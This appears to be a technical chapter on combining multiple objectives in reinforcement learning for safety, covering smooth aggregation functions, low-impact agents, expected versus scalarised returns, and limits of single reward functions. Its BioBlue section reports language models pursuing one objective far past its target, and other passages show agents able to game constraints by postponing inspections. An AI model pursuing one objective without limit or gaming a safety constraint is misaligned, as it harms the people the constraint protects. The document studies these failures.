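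Under SFELLA, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another, but the gain required rises very steeply with the size of the loss. A loss of 1 requires a gain of about 4.6, a loss of 2 about 594, and a loss of 3 about 194 million. This might suit a designer who wants a constraint to hold almost always but to give way in an extreme emergency, such as a fire throughout a hospital.

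One reason to use smooth functions is that nobody may know where to put a threshold. Smith and colleagues add that letting an objective lose priority gradually may be closer to what people want than giving it full priority up to some level and none beyond it. Smooth functions also have no abrupt changes, and they give a learning agent some credit for every improvement.

Their weakness is that their choices depend on the scale of the scores. Applied to the care robot's original scores, ELA selects a2. If the designer multiplies both scores by 10, the curve becomes much sharper and ELA selects a3, as maximin does. If she multiplies only autonomy by 6, it selects a4. These multipliers affect the trade-off between objectives, as weights and thresholds do in other methods, but they are harder to interpret than "at least 0.5 of autonomy". Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores between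 about −3 and 3, and suggest that future agents could learn to rescale their objectives.

### Low-impact agents

Researchers have tested these rules mostly on low-impact agents, which should do their task without needless changes to their surroundings. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gave such an agent one reward for its task and another for its impact. According to Smith and colleagues, the agent often found policies that balanced the two when it used thresholded lexicographic rules. During learning, however, it sometimes stopped doing anything useful, because every action that would advance the task carried too much risk of breaking the constraint.

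Smith and colleagues then compared the threshold rule with their own functions in four small grid worlds from the 2021 work. In Breakable Bottles, the agent must deliver two bottles along a short corridor. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile between the ends, and a dropped bottle breaks. Unbreakable Bottles is the same except that the agent can pick up what it drops. In Doors, the fastest route leads through doors that the agent ought to close behind it, which takes extra moves. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slower route using a push that it can undo.

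The agent saw its task reward and its impact reward. The researchers judged it by a score hidden from it, which is the task reward minus a penalty for lasting damage, for example 50 points for every bottle left on the ground. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, tested it for another 100, and repeated every condition 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score in training and in testing for an unweighted sum, SFELLA and the threshold rule.

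| World | Sum, during | SFELLA, during | Threshold, during | Sum, after | SFELLA, after | Threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

In three of the four worlds, both non-linear rules ended up performing much better than the sum. In the fourth, Unbreakable Bottles, all three performed almost equally, because the agent can reverse the damage and so gains little from caution.

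SFELLA made fewer serious mistakes during learning than the threshold rule in every world except Sokoban. The gap was widest in Breakable Bottles, where the threshold agent sometimes got stuck. Once it had picked up two bottles, any step towards the goal risked dropping one, and it ignored the task reward until the constraint was satisfied. In some runs its progress on the task stalled around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, when it was exploring less and no longer got into that position. For a robot that has to learn among real people and bottles, mistakes during learning matter as much as the final policy.

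The result is the opposite in Sokoban. SFELLA's final score there is 4.36, which would be the average if 19 of 100 runs found the safe solution, worth 40, and the other 81 jammed the box in the corner, for −4. Smith and colleagues suggest that in Sokoban the agent may need to get the constraint right before it pursues the task, as a lexicographic order makes it do.

They also multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. When they rescaled the task reward, the threshold rule's scores stayed the same in three worlds and almost the same in Unbreakable Bottles. Theory predicts this, because the rule uses the task reward only to break ties, and rescaling doesn't change the order of the options. SFELLA depended much more on the scale. In Sokoban it reached 40 when they multiplied the task reward by 0.01, and also when they multiplied the impact reward by 10.

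Rescaling the impact reward without adjusting the threshold hurt the threshold rule. When impacts shrank to a hundredth of their size, its final scores fell from 36 to 17.32 in Breakable Bottles, from 43 to 25 in Doors and from 40 to −4 in Sokoban, presumably because even serious damage now satisfied the constraint. The rule needs no exchange rate between safety and the task, but it does need an accurate threshold. It had one in the original experiments because the earlier researchers had tuned the threshold to these worlds.

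ELA did well only in Breakable Bottles. Task rewards in these worlds run into the tens, and ELA turns almost every success of that size into a value very close to 1, so it barely distinguishes a quick success from a slow one. SEBA scored about the same as the plain sum, perhaps because squaring a penalty of 1 leaves it at 1. SEBA also assumes that impact rewards are never positive, but in these worlds an agent earns a positive reward for undoing damage, which SEBA turns into a penalty.

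In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues tried to show that SFELLA learns well because it is smooth. They rounded the values that go into the function, so that it rose in steps, and measured performance during learning in Breakable Bottles. Rounding the impact values to the nearest 0.01 gave a score of 6.61, to the nearest 1 gave 4.08, and to the nearest 100 gave 1.39. The last score proves little, because rounding to the nearest 100 turns nearly all the impact values in this world into zero. The drop from 6.61 to 4.08 is better evidence, but in Doors the same change raised the score slightly, from 4.02 to 4.64.

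The last experiment compared SFELLA with an older function called MORE, which leads to the same behaviour as ELA. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink, and could also collect gold, which somewhat reduced both supplies. When a visit to the gold tile was worth 16 times its starting value, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent about 40. The MORE agent visited the tile less often once the gold became very valuable, because a few visits gave it nearly all the utility it could get. The SFELLA agent ended with slightly less food and drink than the MORE agent.

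Smith and colleagues count this responsiveness in favour of SFELLA. It is desirable if food and drink represent two goods among several, since an agent that gives up a large amount of gold to avoid a trivial shortage is wasteful. But if they represent the safety of other people, an alignment constraint should prevent the agent from accepting a little more harm as the gold becomes more valuable. Pihlakas similarly distinguishes safety objectives from performance objectives. He would treat many safety objectives as soft constraints, which the agent can trade off a little at first but which gain weight exponentially as the violation grows. Others would be hard constraints that the agent could not trade for performance, although it could still balance them against each other.

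### Homeostasis and language models

Under a threshold utility, any amount above the threshold adds nothing, but for many biological needs excess is harmful. Too much water is as dangerous to a body as too little. Biologists call the regulation of such quantities homeostasis, and a homeostatic objective has a utility shaped like an upside-down U that peaks at a target value. An agent with several such objectives has to attend to whichever has drifted furthest from its target, and has no reason to pursue any of them without limit.

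Pihlakas has built grid worlds around this idea. In one, an agent must keep its food and water within a healthy range while it collects gold and silver. Eating does not make up for thirst. More gold and silver is always better, but the agent must gather some of each.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) turned the same principles into text-only tests for language models. It tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps for each benchmark. At every step the model received the state of the simulation, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one number per objective. It received no total score or aggregation rule. The tests therefore examine whether a model given a vector of rewards will balance the objectives sensibly without being told how.

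Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target of 100, but when there were two independent quantities, both models in some runs pushed one far beyond its target. In one run GPT-4o mini began well, then started to raise its intake of the second resource by 5 units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above the target. The benchmark gives 1 point per unit consumed and subtracts 10 points per unit of excess, so the model gained 325 points on that step and lost about 110,000. In another run the same model kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps but finished with one 227 too high.

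In another benchmark, the models divided 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns and were penalized for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even division, but from step 11 it put everything into the first goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Over the whole run it earned about 254 points from the two goals, while an even division would have earned about 337. On the last step alone, the imbalance penalty was 460 points, and the extra units added less than one point. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still made the same mistake in at least one run.

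Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often these failures occur overall, but they publish all the logs, so a reader could count them. Some runs succeeded from start to finish, and the much stronger models of 2026 may behave differently. Still, the failed runs show that separate, clearly labelled rewards did not reliably make these two models balance their objectives.

The cause of these failures is unknown. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, suggests that developers train language models on linear combinations of rewards, under which it is often good enough to pursue one objective and neglect the others. The post notes that a 2022 Anthropic paper describes a linear weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness. This explanation would connect the failures directly to the choice of aggregation rule,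 but Pihlakas and colleagues did not test it. A test would require training two otherwise identical models, one on a weighted sum and one on a sum of concave utilities, and running both on the benchmark.

The paper also considers a competing explanation that does not involve utilities. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and a long history of past actions is a strong pattern. GPT-4o mini's steady increases of 5 units look like the continuation of a number series. In the sustainability benchmark, where a model harvests a resource that grows back, the same model repeated the harvests 2, 3, 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20, although it could safely have taken more. An agent maximising its harvest would have taken more, so copying explains that run better than runaway maximisation does.

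## Combining utilities before or after averaging

An agent that is uncertain about an action's outcome must both average over the possible outcomes and combine its objectives, and it can do these in either order. An agent built on the 2018 proposal averages first, then applies its thresholds. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but for a non-linear rule it can determine whether a constraint protects every patient or only patients on average.

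### The two criteria

Let G be the vector of returns from one run of a policy, with one total per objective, and let u be an aggregation rule that turns a vector into a number. If E stands for the probability-weighted average, the two criteria are

Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

SER scores the average result, while ESR scores each possible result and averages the scores. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, note that the two always give the same score for a weighted sum, because fixed weights can be applied before or after averaging without changing the total.

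Suppose the care robot tosses a fair coin. On heads it takes a1, which gives the patient a compliance of 1 and an autonomy of 0. On tails it takes a2, which gives a compliance of 0.5 and an autonomy of 1. With weights of 0.6 for compliance and 0.4 for autonomy, a1 scores 0.6 and a2 scores 0.7, so the average score is 0.65. The average vector, (0.75, 0.5), also scores 0.65.

Now suppose the robot must provide autonomy of at least 0.5. Under SER the coin passes, because its average autonomy is exactly 0.5. It also beats a4, whose scores are (0.7, 0.5), because it has more compliance on average. Yet half the time the patient has no autonomy at all. The single formula that selected a4 earlier, 10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance, gives these scores:

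| Option | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| a4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Fair coin between a1 and a2 | 5.75 | 3.25 |

Under SER, the fair coin is the best of the robot's options, including all other mixtures of the five actions. Under ESR, it is much worse than a4, because it ends in a1 half the time and a1 scores only 1.

The problem would remain even if the robot were forbidden to toss coins. A treatment that leaves half of all patients in full control of their lives and the other half with no control has the same average autonomy, and the robot might choose it without tossing a coin.

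### Independence

ESR is ordinary expected utility theory. If an outcome is a complete run with utility U = u(G), then an ESR agent averages U over outcomes, as the walker with the umbrella did. The agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with any real-valued rule. A vector and a rule are therefore still equivalent to a single utility function under uncertainty, if the agent applies the rule before averaging.

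SER with a non-linear rule can violate the independence axiom, which requires an agent comparing two lotteries to ignore what they have in common. The care robot prefers a4 to a2, by 5.7 to 5.5. It should therefore prefer "a1 on heads, a4 on tails" to "a1 on heads, a2 on tails", since the two lotteries differ only on tails. But the first lottery's average vector, (0.85, 0.25), scores 3.35 and the second's scores 5.75, so the robot prefers the second. When the robot chooses a2 alone, half of the autonomy it provides is surplus and does not raise the score. In the lottery, that surplus makes up for the lack of autonomy under a1, even though it goes to a different patient or arrives on a different day.

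No single utility function over outcomes can reproduce these preferences, so an SER agent with this rule is not an expected utility maximiser. This departure from expected utility theory does not by itself favour SER, because here it harms the patient. Some non-linear rules are consistent with expected utility theory under SER. For example, the square of a positive weighted sum ranks all lotteries in the same order as the weighted sum itself.

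The coin also makes the plan hard to carry out, because a fresh toss is worth 5.75, more than either a1 (worth 1) or a2 (worth 5.5). A robot that applied its rule again after each toss would always prefer to toss again, and would never treat the patient.

### Plans that look worse later

An agent can change its mind even when nothing is random. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example with two steps and two objectives. In the first state, the agent has only one action, which earns (1, 0). In the second, it chooses between X, which earns (2, 20), and Y, which earns (3, 1).

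The agent uses a Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) rule with a reference point of (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19. A plan's score is the negative of its largest weighted distance from that point on either objective, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Total from the first state | Score | Total from the second state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
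| Y | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

X is the better plan at the start, but Y is better one step later. The ranking changes because at the second state the agent no longer counts the (1, 0) it has already earned, even though it has learned nothing new. This could not happen with a weighted sum, because leaving out past rewards lowers every option's score by the same amount. Under the Chebyshev rule, counting the extra unit of the first objective raises X's score from −1.5 to −0.5 but leaves Y's at −1, because Y's score depends on its shortfall on the second objective.

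Even if the agent can randomise, the best policy still depends on the state from which it is judged. Under SER, the best policy judged from the first state chooses X with probability 0.75 and scores −0.25, while the best policy judged from the second state chooses X with probability 0.25 and scores −0.75.

Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy "contradictory" if it is best from the starting state but not from a later one, and warns that most existing algorithms cannot detect such policies because they check only the starting state. Whether the contradiction is a fault depends on the agent's situation. If the earlier reward of (1, 0) still matters to the user, the agent should add it to later rewards, and X remains the better plan. But if the agent might start a new task in the second state, it has no earlier reward to add, and Y is the right choice there.

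### When a best policy exists

With a single additive reward and finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy at least as good as every other from every state. Rodriguez-Soto examines how much of this guarantee holds under other rules. The table gives sufficient conditions, but a best policy may exist without them. A rule "without jumps" is continuous, meaning that small changes in the totals never cause a sudden change in the score.

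| Criterion | Some policy is best from a given starting state | One policy is best from every state |
|---|---|---|
| SER | Any rule without jumps | A weighted sum, or a strictly increasing function of one |
| ESR | Any rule without jumps, if the policy may use memory | A weighted sum |

The SER result for a given starting state holds because the average vectors that policies can reach form a closed and bounded region, and a continuous function attains a maximum on such a region.

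It is not enough that the rule always rewards more of each objective. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action that earns (1, 0) and one that earns (0, 1), and its rule is

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above 0

If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its average result is (p, 1 − p). Under SER this scores 2 − p/2 for any p above 0, but only 1 when p is 0. For example, p = 0.1 scores 1.95 and p = 0.01 scores 1.995. No policy is optimal, because for any p above 0, a smaller p above 0 scores higher. If x counted safety inspections and y counted output, the agent could always raise its score by inspecting less often, as long as it didn't stop entirely.

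The thresholded lexicographic order avoids this problem under SER, even though no single continuous function represents it. At each stage the agent maximises a continuous function over a closed and bounded region, and the options that tie for the maximum form another such region, so at least one option always remains after the last stage.

Under ESR, every task with a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible rewards has a best policy, whatever the rule. The agent has only finitely many deterministic plans, even counting those that depend on past events, and a random mixture of plans never has a higher average score than the best plan in it. Endless tasks may have no best policy. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step, forever, with a discount factor of 0.1. The rule adds the two totals if both are positive and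 otherwise gives a negative score. Taking the first action only at the first step scores about 112. Taking it only at the second step scores about 1,011, and only at the third about 1,101. The agent always gains by delaying the action one more step, but never taking it gives a negative score. A designer who required "at least one inspection" in this form would give the agent a reason to put it off indefinitely.

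A single policy that is best from every state is much harder to guarantee. Rodriguez-Soto shows that even a smooth rule that always rewards more of each objective can leave no such policy under either criterion, because the best plan may change from one state to another, as in the Chebyshev example.

### Memory and randomisation

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) uses a small example to show why an agent may need to remember its rewards. The first step earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and both lead to the same state. The agent then chooses to add either (4, 0) or (0, 4). Its utility is the lower of the two totals, as it might be for an agent concerned with fairness between two people.

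An agent that remembers the first reward can then collect the opposite one, so it finishes every run with (4, 4) and scores 4. An agent that sees only its present state will choose wrongly half the time, whatever its policy. Those runs finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and score 0, so its ESR score is 2.

Under SER, however, randomising can replace memory. If the forgetful agent chooses at random with equal probabilities, its average total is (4, 4), which scores 4. Rodriguez-Soto proves more generally that, under SER, if a best policy exists from a given starting state, some policy without memory is equally good from that state, though it may have to randomise. An SER agent that is not allowed to randomise can still need memory. In this example, it scores only 2 without it.

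The example is also a counterexample to one of Rodriguez-Soto's results. Under an unproved assumption about which returns are possible, the paper concludes that for any continuous utility function, some memoryless policy is best from a given state under ESR. Taking the lower total is a continuous function, and the example satisfies the assumption, yet memory doubles the score. The conclusion holds only if the comparison excludes policies with memory.

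The agent needs memory because its utility function is non-linear, not because it has several objectives. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent has a single reward. It first earns 10, then chooses between 19 for certain and a gamble that pays 30 or 10 with equal chances. Its utility function rises steeply between 10 and 20. If the agent counts the first 10, the gamble leads to a total of 40 or 20 and has an expected utility of 300, against 290 for the certain option. If it forgets the first 10, the gamble has an expected utility of only 155, against 181 for the certain option.

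Agents usually keep this memory by adding the running total of past rewards to their description of the current state. Vamplew and Foale point out that such an agent must keep receiving rewards after training. An agent with an ordinary additive reward does not need them, because its trained policy depends only on the state. This difference can be a problem in robotics. Researchers have used thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to measure success while training robots to fold clothes and open doors, but a robot in someone's home would not normally have that equipment. If the missing reward measures harm, the robot can no longer track how much harm it has already done.

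Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards from what the robot can observe. This works well for SER, which depends only on averages, but it can fail badly under ESR. In the example above, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), on every run. This prediction doesn't help the agent choose what to add next, so its score falls from 4 to 2. If another first action guaranteed (3, 3), the agent should take it and score 3. An agent that will have to rely on predicted rewards should therefore train with them from the beginning.

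### Learning a threshold under uncertainty

Remembering rewards does not solve every problem under SER. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates this with a task called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. For each leg, it can take a slow, safe, indirect route, a direct route on which pirates may attack, or a teleporter that is instant but fails more often. The table gives the chance of success and the average time for each leg.

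| Route | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.00, time 12 | 1.00, time 10 |
| Direct | 0.90, time 5.5 | 0.90, time 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85, time 0 | 0.85, time 0 |

The agent should minimise its average time while completing at least 88 per cent of its missions. The best of the nine deterministic plans is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one. This plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 14.5 on average.

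Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, do not reliably find this plan. They estimate the returns that follow each action in each state, and choose the action whose estimates the rule ranks highest. At B, the teleporter fails the threshold, while the direct route passes with a 90 per cent chance of success and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses the direct route home. With a direct return, only the indirect outward route keeps the whole mission's chance of success above 88 per cent, so the agent chooses that route out. The resulting plan has the same 90 per cent chance of success as the best one but takes 19.9 instead of 14.5.

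The mistake happens at B. A ship that went out by the direct route has already used up most of the risk that the mission allows, so it should return by the safe route. But a ship that reaches B has survived, so its record of rewards shows no failure. To choose correctly at B, the agent has to account for ships lost in other runs, which a running total of its own rewards does not include. Under an ordinary expected utility function, the independence axiom ensures that events that can no longer happen do not affect the choice.

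Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, trained a standard learner on this task 20 times, for 20,000 missions each. It finished with the best plan in one run and the inferior plan in 13. In two runs it finished with a plan that broke the 88 per cent requirement, because a small error in an estimate can push an option across a threshold. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, the estimates became more accurate, but all 20 runs finished with the inferior plan.

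Ding and colleagues also changed the reward so that a failed mission earned −1 instead of 0, and adjusted the threshold to match. The learner tracks the average reward of the actions it has taken, so a ship that had used the direct route now arrived at B with a record of −0.1. With a falling learning rate, all 20 runs found the best plan. They then inserted one extra state between the choice of the direct route and the pirate attack, so the penalty no longer attached to the action that created the risk. In this version, with a constant learning rate, none of the 20 runs found the best plan. Another version of the learner, which also estimated what happened in missions that never visited the present state, succeeded in 15 of 20 runs on the original task.

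These failures affect a family of learning methods, and other methods may avoid them. Vamplew and colleagues suggest methods that adjust and judge a policy as a whole. They also find that a random mixture beats every deterministic plan that meets the requirement. If the ship always returns by the indirect route, and goes out by teleporter 65 per cent of the time and by the indirect route otherwise, it succeeds in 90.25 per cent of missions and takes 13.2 on average. If it goes out by teleporter 80 per cent of the time instead, the success rate falls to exactly 88 per cent and the average time to 11.2. This second mixture is the best policy if the requirement is "at least 88 per cent". The paper's formula requires "more than 88 per cent", and under that requirement no mixture is best, because the agent can always get a little closer to the limit.

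### Matching the criterion to the constraint

SER suits harms that accumulate and can offset one another. A factory's emissions on a bad day may matter little if the yearly total is low. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two commuters. One has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75 per cent of the time, so averages matter to her. The other must not be late on any day, so being on time one day does not make up for being late on another. Medical treatment is a common example for ESR, since a patient usually goes through it once and does not benefit from other patients' good results.

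A limit on the probability of an accident fits SER, because the accident rate is the average of a record that is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. ESR has no natural way to express a limit such as "at most 12 per cent". Vamplew and colleagues reject ESR for Space Traders because the agent would avoid all risk of failure by taking the slow route both ways, for a total time of 22. A designer could instead add a fixed time penalty for each failure, but no size of penalty leads to the direct-then-indirect plan. With a penalty below 90, the agent prefers to teleport on at least one leg, and above 90 it takes the slow route both ways.

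An overall accident rate may not show who bears the risk. Vamplew and colleagues discuss a planning problem in which an action leads to one branch with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8, and the overall chance of success must be at least 0.6. On the more likely branch, the only useful plan succeeds 75 per cent of the time. On the other, the agent can choose a plan with a cost of 50 that always succeeds or one with a cost of 10 that succeeds half the time. Under SER it chooses the lower-cost plan, since the overall success rate is still 0.7. If the branches were two groups of patients, the smaller group would get a treatment that fails half the time, even though one that always works is available.

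SER has a further weakness with very large accidents. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a thousand people has the same average harm as injuring one person for certain. If the designer considers the risk of the large accident worse, she must build that judgement into the utility for harm before the agent averages it.

ESR is not always safer. The agent that capped its count of paperclips in each possible outcome, as ESR requires, might go on recounting them forever, whereas the agent that capped the average could stop. A designer may therefore want to treat the task and the constraint differently. For the care robot, she could replace the autonomy score with a record of whether each patient has autonomy of at least 0.5, and require the average of that record to be at least 0.99. Flipping a coin between a1 and a2 would score 0.5 and fail, while a4 would score 1 and pass. But under this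 rule the robot would still choose a1 for one patient in a hundred, because that would raise average compliance slightly.

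## What a single reward function cannot express

A designer who wants a robot to avoid harm first, and to consider its task only afterwards, can write that priority as a lexicographic order over two utilities, but may be unable to write it as a single utility function. Economists established this in the 1950s, and recent theorems extend the result to MDPs and to other non-linear rules. How much the theorems rule out depends on whether a reward has to rank every policy correctly or only rank the right one first.

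### Lexicographic preferences

Suppose each option has a safety score x and a task score y, which can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. The option with the higher safety score is better, and the task score matters only when safety scores are equal. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function U can assign real numbers to all these options so that better options always get higher numbers.

For any safety score x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so U(x, 1) must be greater than U(x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two values. If x′ is a higher safety score, even (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x. Every safety score therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction. But it is possible to list all the fractions one after another, and impossible to list all the real numbers between 0 and 1,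 so there are too few fractions for every gap to contain one, and no such U can exist.

The proof needs a continuous range of scores. A designer can always number five actions from worst to best, but an agent that may randomise has a continuous range of policies even if it has only a few actions. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with three actions, which earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first objective has priority. Consider the weighted sum αx + (1 − α)y. An equal mixture of the second and third actions earns (0.5, 1) on average. Taking the first action with probability 0.501 and the second otherwise earns (0.501, 0.499), which should rank higher. The weighted sum agrees only if α is above about 0.998. If the probability falls to 0.5001, α must be above about 0.9998. No α below 1 works for every such comparison, and α = 1 ignores the second objective, so it fails to rank (1, 1) above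 (1, 0). (Rodriguez-Soto's own comparison uses only mixtures of the first two actions, for which any α above 0.5 gives the right order.)

A lexicographic order violates only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, continuity, because it gives safety absolute priority. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without this axiom, a vector utility can still represent the agent's preferences. The agent averages each entry over the possible outcomes and compares the averages lexicographically. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a more direct derivation. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extended Hausner's result to MDPs. They identify a condition under which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences and a two-entry reward is necessary. They also find that the best policies under lexicographic rewards keep many of the convenient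 properties of those under a single reward.

### One reward for several objectives

Skalse and Abate examine a much wider class of rules. They start with an environment that has k Markov rewards, and write Jᵢ(π) for the average return of policy π on reward i. An aggregation rule then ranks all policies by their vectors of averages, so these are rules under SER. A single Markov reward expresses the rule if, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, it puts all policies in the same order. Their theorem is that this is possible only if the weighted sum

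R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

also gives that order for some set of weights, which may be zero or negative.

No single reward function can reproduce maximin's ranking in the care robot example. Under maximin, a2 scores 0.5 and a1 scores 0. A fair coin toss between them gives average compliance of 0.75 and average autonomy of 0.5, so it also scores 0.5. Suppose a single reward function assigns r₁ to a1 and r₂ to a2. The coin toss is then worth (r₁ + r₂)/2, which must equal r₂ because maximin ranks the coin toss and a2 equally. That makes r₁ equal to r₂, but maximin ranks a2 above a1.

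The general proof describes each policy by a list m(π) with one number for every pair of a state and an action. Each number is the expected amount of time that the policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps discounted as usual. The value of a policy under any Markov reward is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) m(π)(s, a)

Suppose R gives the same policy order as the rule. If two policies have equal averages on all k objectives, the rule ranks them equally, so R must do so too. Any change to the list that leaves every Jᵢ the same must therefore leave J the same. The lists for all policies fill a solid region, and from a point inside it one can move a short way in any direction that the region's space allows, so the property holds in every direction. By a standard result in linear algebra, J must then be a weighted sum of the Jᵢ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the order. (The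 published proof calls the region open, which it is not, because it includes its own boundary. One interior point is enough.)

John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the theorem about rewards, objectives take the place of people. Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and allowed every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over them, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof.

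Their theorem does not apply to the formula 10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance, which gives the care robot one reward per action, is not a weighted sum, and selects a4. The theorem covers only rules that depend on averages, and any such rule must rank a4 equally with a coin toss between a3 and a5, which has the same average compliance (0.7) and autonomy (0.5). The formula is a rule under ESR when used as a reward for each action, and it gives 5.7 to a4 but only 4.7 to the toss.

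The theorem also assumes that all objectives share one discount factor. Without that assumption, a single Markov reward may fail to express even the sum of the objectives, as Silviu Pitis and colleagues showed in 2022. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between 3 units of task reward, with a discount factor of 0.5, and 1 unit of safety reward, with a discount factor of 0.9. Valued from the start, the task reward is worth more at the first step (3 versus 1), but the safety reward is worth more at the third (0.81 versus 0.75). The best plan therefore switches from task to safety even though the state has not changed, and no Markov reward with a constant discount factor makes such a switch necessary.

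### Which rules fail

Skalse and Abate use their theorem to find the conditions under which a single Markov reward can express each of four rules. The table lists these conditions.

| Rule | A single Markov reward works only if |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | any two objectives that vary between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite ways |
| Maximin | one objective has the lowest score for every policy |
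| Counting how many thresholds a policy meets | every policy meets the same thresholds |
| Maximising one objective once another reaches a threshold | the two objectives rank policies identically, or the threshold makes no difference |

A lexicographic order that puts safety first always ranks a policy with higher average safety above one with lower, and uses task performance only to break ties. An earlier theorem by Skalse and co-authors implies that a Markov reward can guarantee the first property only by ranking policies exactly as safety does, so it cannot also use the task to break ties.

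A Markov reward also cannot express the number of thresholds a policy meets, but for a different reason. If an agent gradually shifts probability from a policy that misses a threshold to one that meets it, the expected return changes gradually, while the number of thresholds met jumps.

The last rule in the table is almost the same as a thresholded lexicographic order, and a single reward function cannot express either one. It would have to rank policies by safety below the threshold and by task performance above it, but it trades safety against task performance at the same rate everywhere.

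The condition for maximin is slightly too strict. Suppose the second objective is always exactly twice the first, and the first is positive for some policies and negative for others. Neither objective is always the lower one, but a single reward still works because both objectives rank the policies in the same order.

The coin toss between a1 and a2 gives a better intuition for these failures than the one Skalse and Abate suggest. Under a single reward, a mixture is always worth the average of its parts, but under maximin it can be worth more. Skalse and Abate instead point to memory, since a Markov reward always has a best policy without memory, while a rule such as maximin may require the agent to remember what it has already earned. Maximin can require this under ESR, but their theorem assumes SER, where maximin doesn't require memory if the agent may randomise.

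An agent can still learn to follow a rule that no single reward expresses. Researchers already have algorithms for lexicographic and constrained objectives. For smooth rules, Skalse and Abate propose to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the rule's score, and to keep adjusting the policy in the direction that raises it. They offer a smooth version of maximin for this purpose:

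Σ Jᵢe^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ)

The formula averages the scores, giving more weight to lower ones, and a larger α makes the weighting more extreme. For a4, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, α = 10 gives about 0.52, close to the minimum. An α near zero gives the ordinary average of 0.6.

### The best policy and the whole order

All these results concern the policy order, which is the ranking of every policy from best to worst. If only the best policy matters, a single reward function is enough for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The designer can make such a policy the best by giving a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action. For the care robot, she gives 0 for a4 and −1 for the rest.

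No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because if the mixture is best, each move is equally good by itself. Under SER, the care robot's threshold rule prefers a coin toss between a1 and a2 to any single action, but no reward can make that toss the only best choice, for the same reason.

Skalse and Abate require the whole order because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. If a robot never learns to perform a4, the reward above gives it no reason to prefer a3, a reasonable compromise, to a1, which leaves the patient no autonomy. The designer also has to know the right action in every state before she can write such a reward, so the agent has little left to work out.

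Most designers, however, do not need a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Misranking two terrible policies does no harm if the agent never has to choose between them. The theorem shows that every Markov reward misranks some policies under a non-linear rule, but not that these include the policies an agent encounters while learning. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent loses by following the best available approximation.

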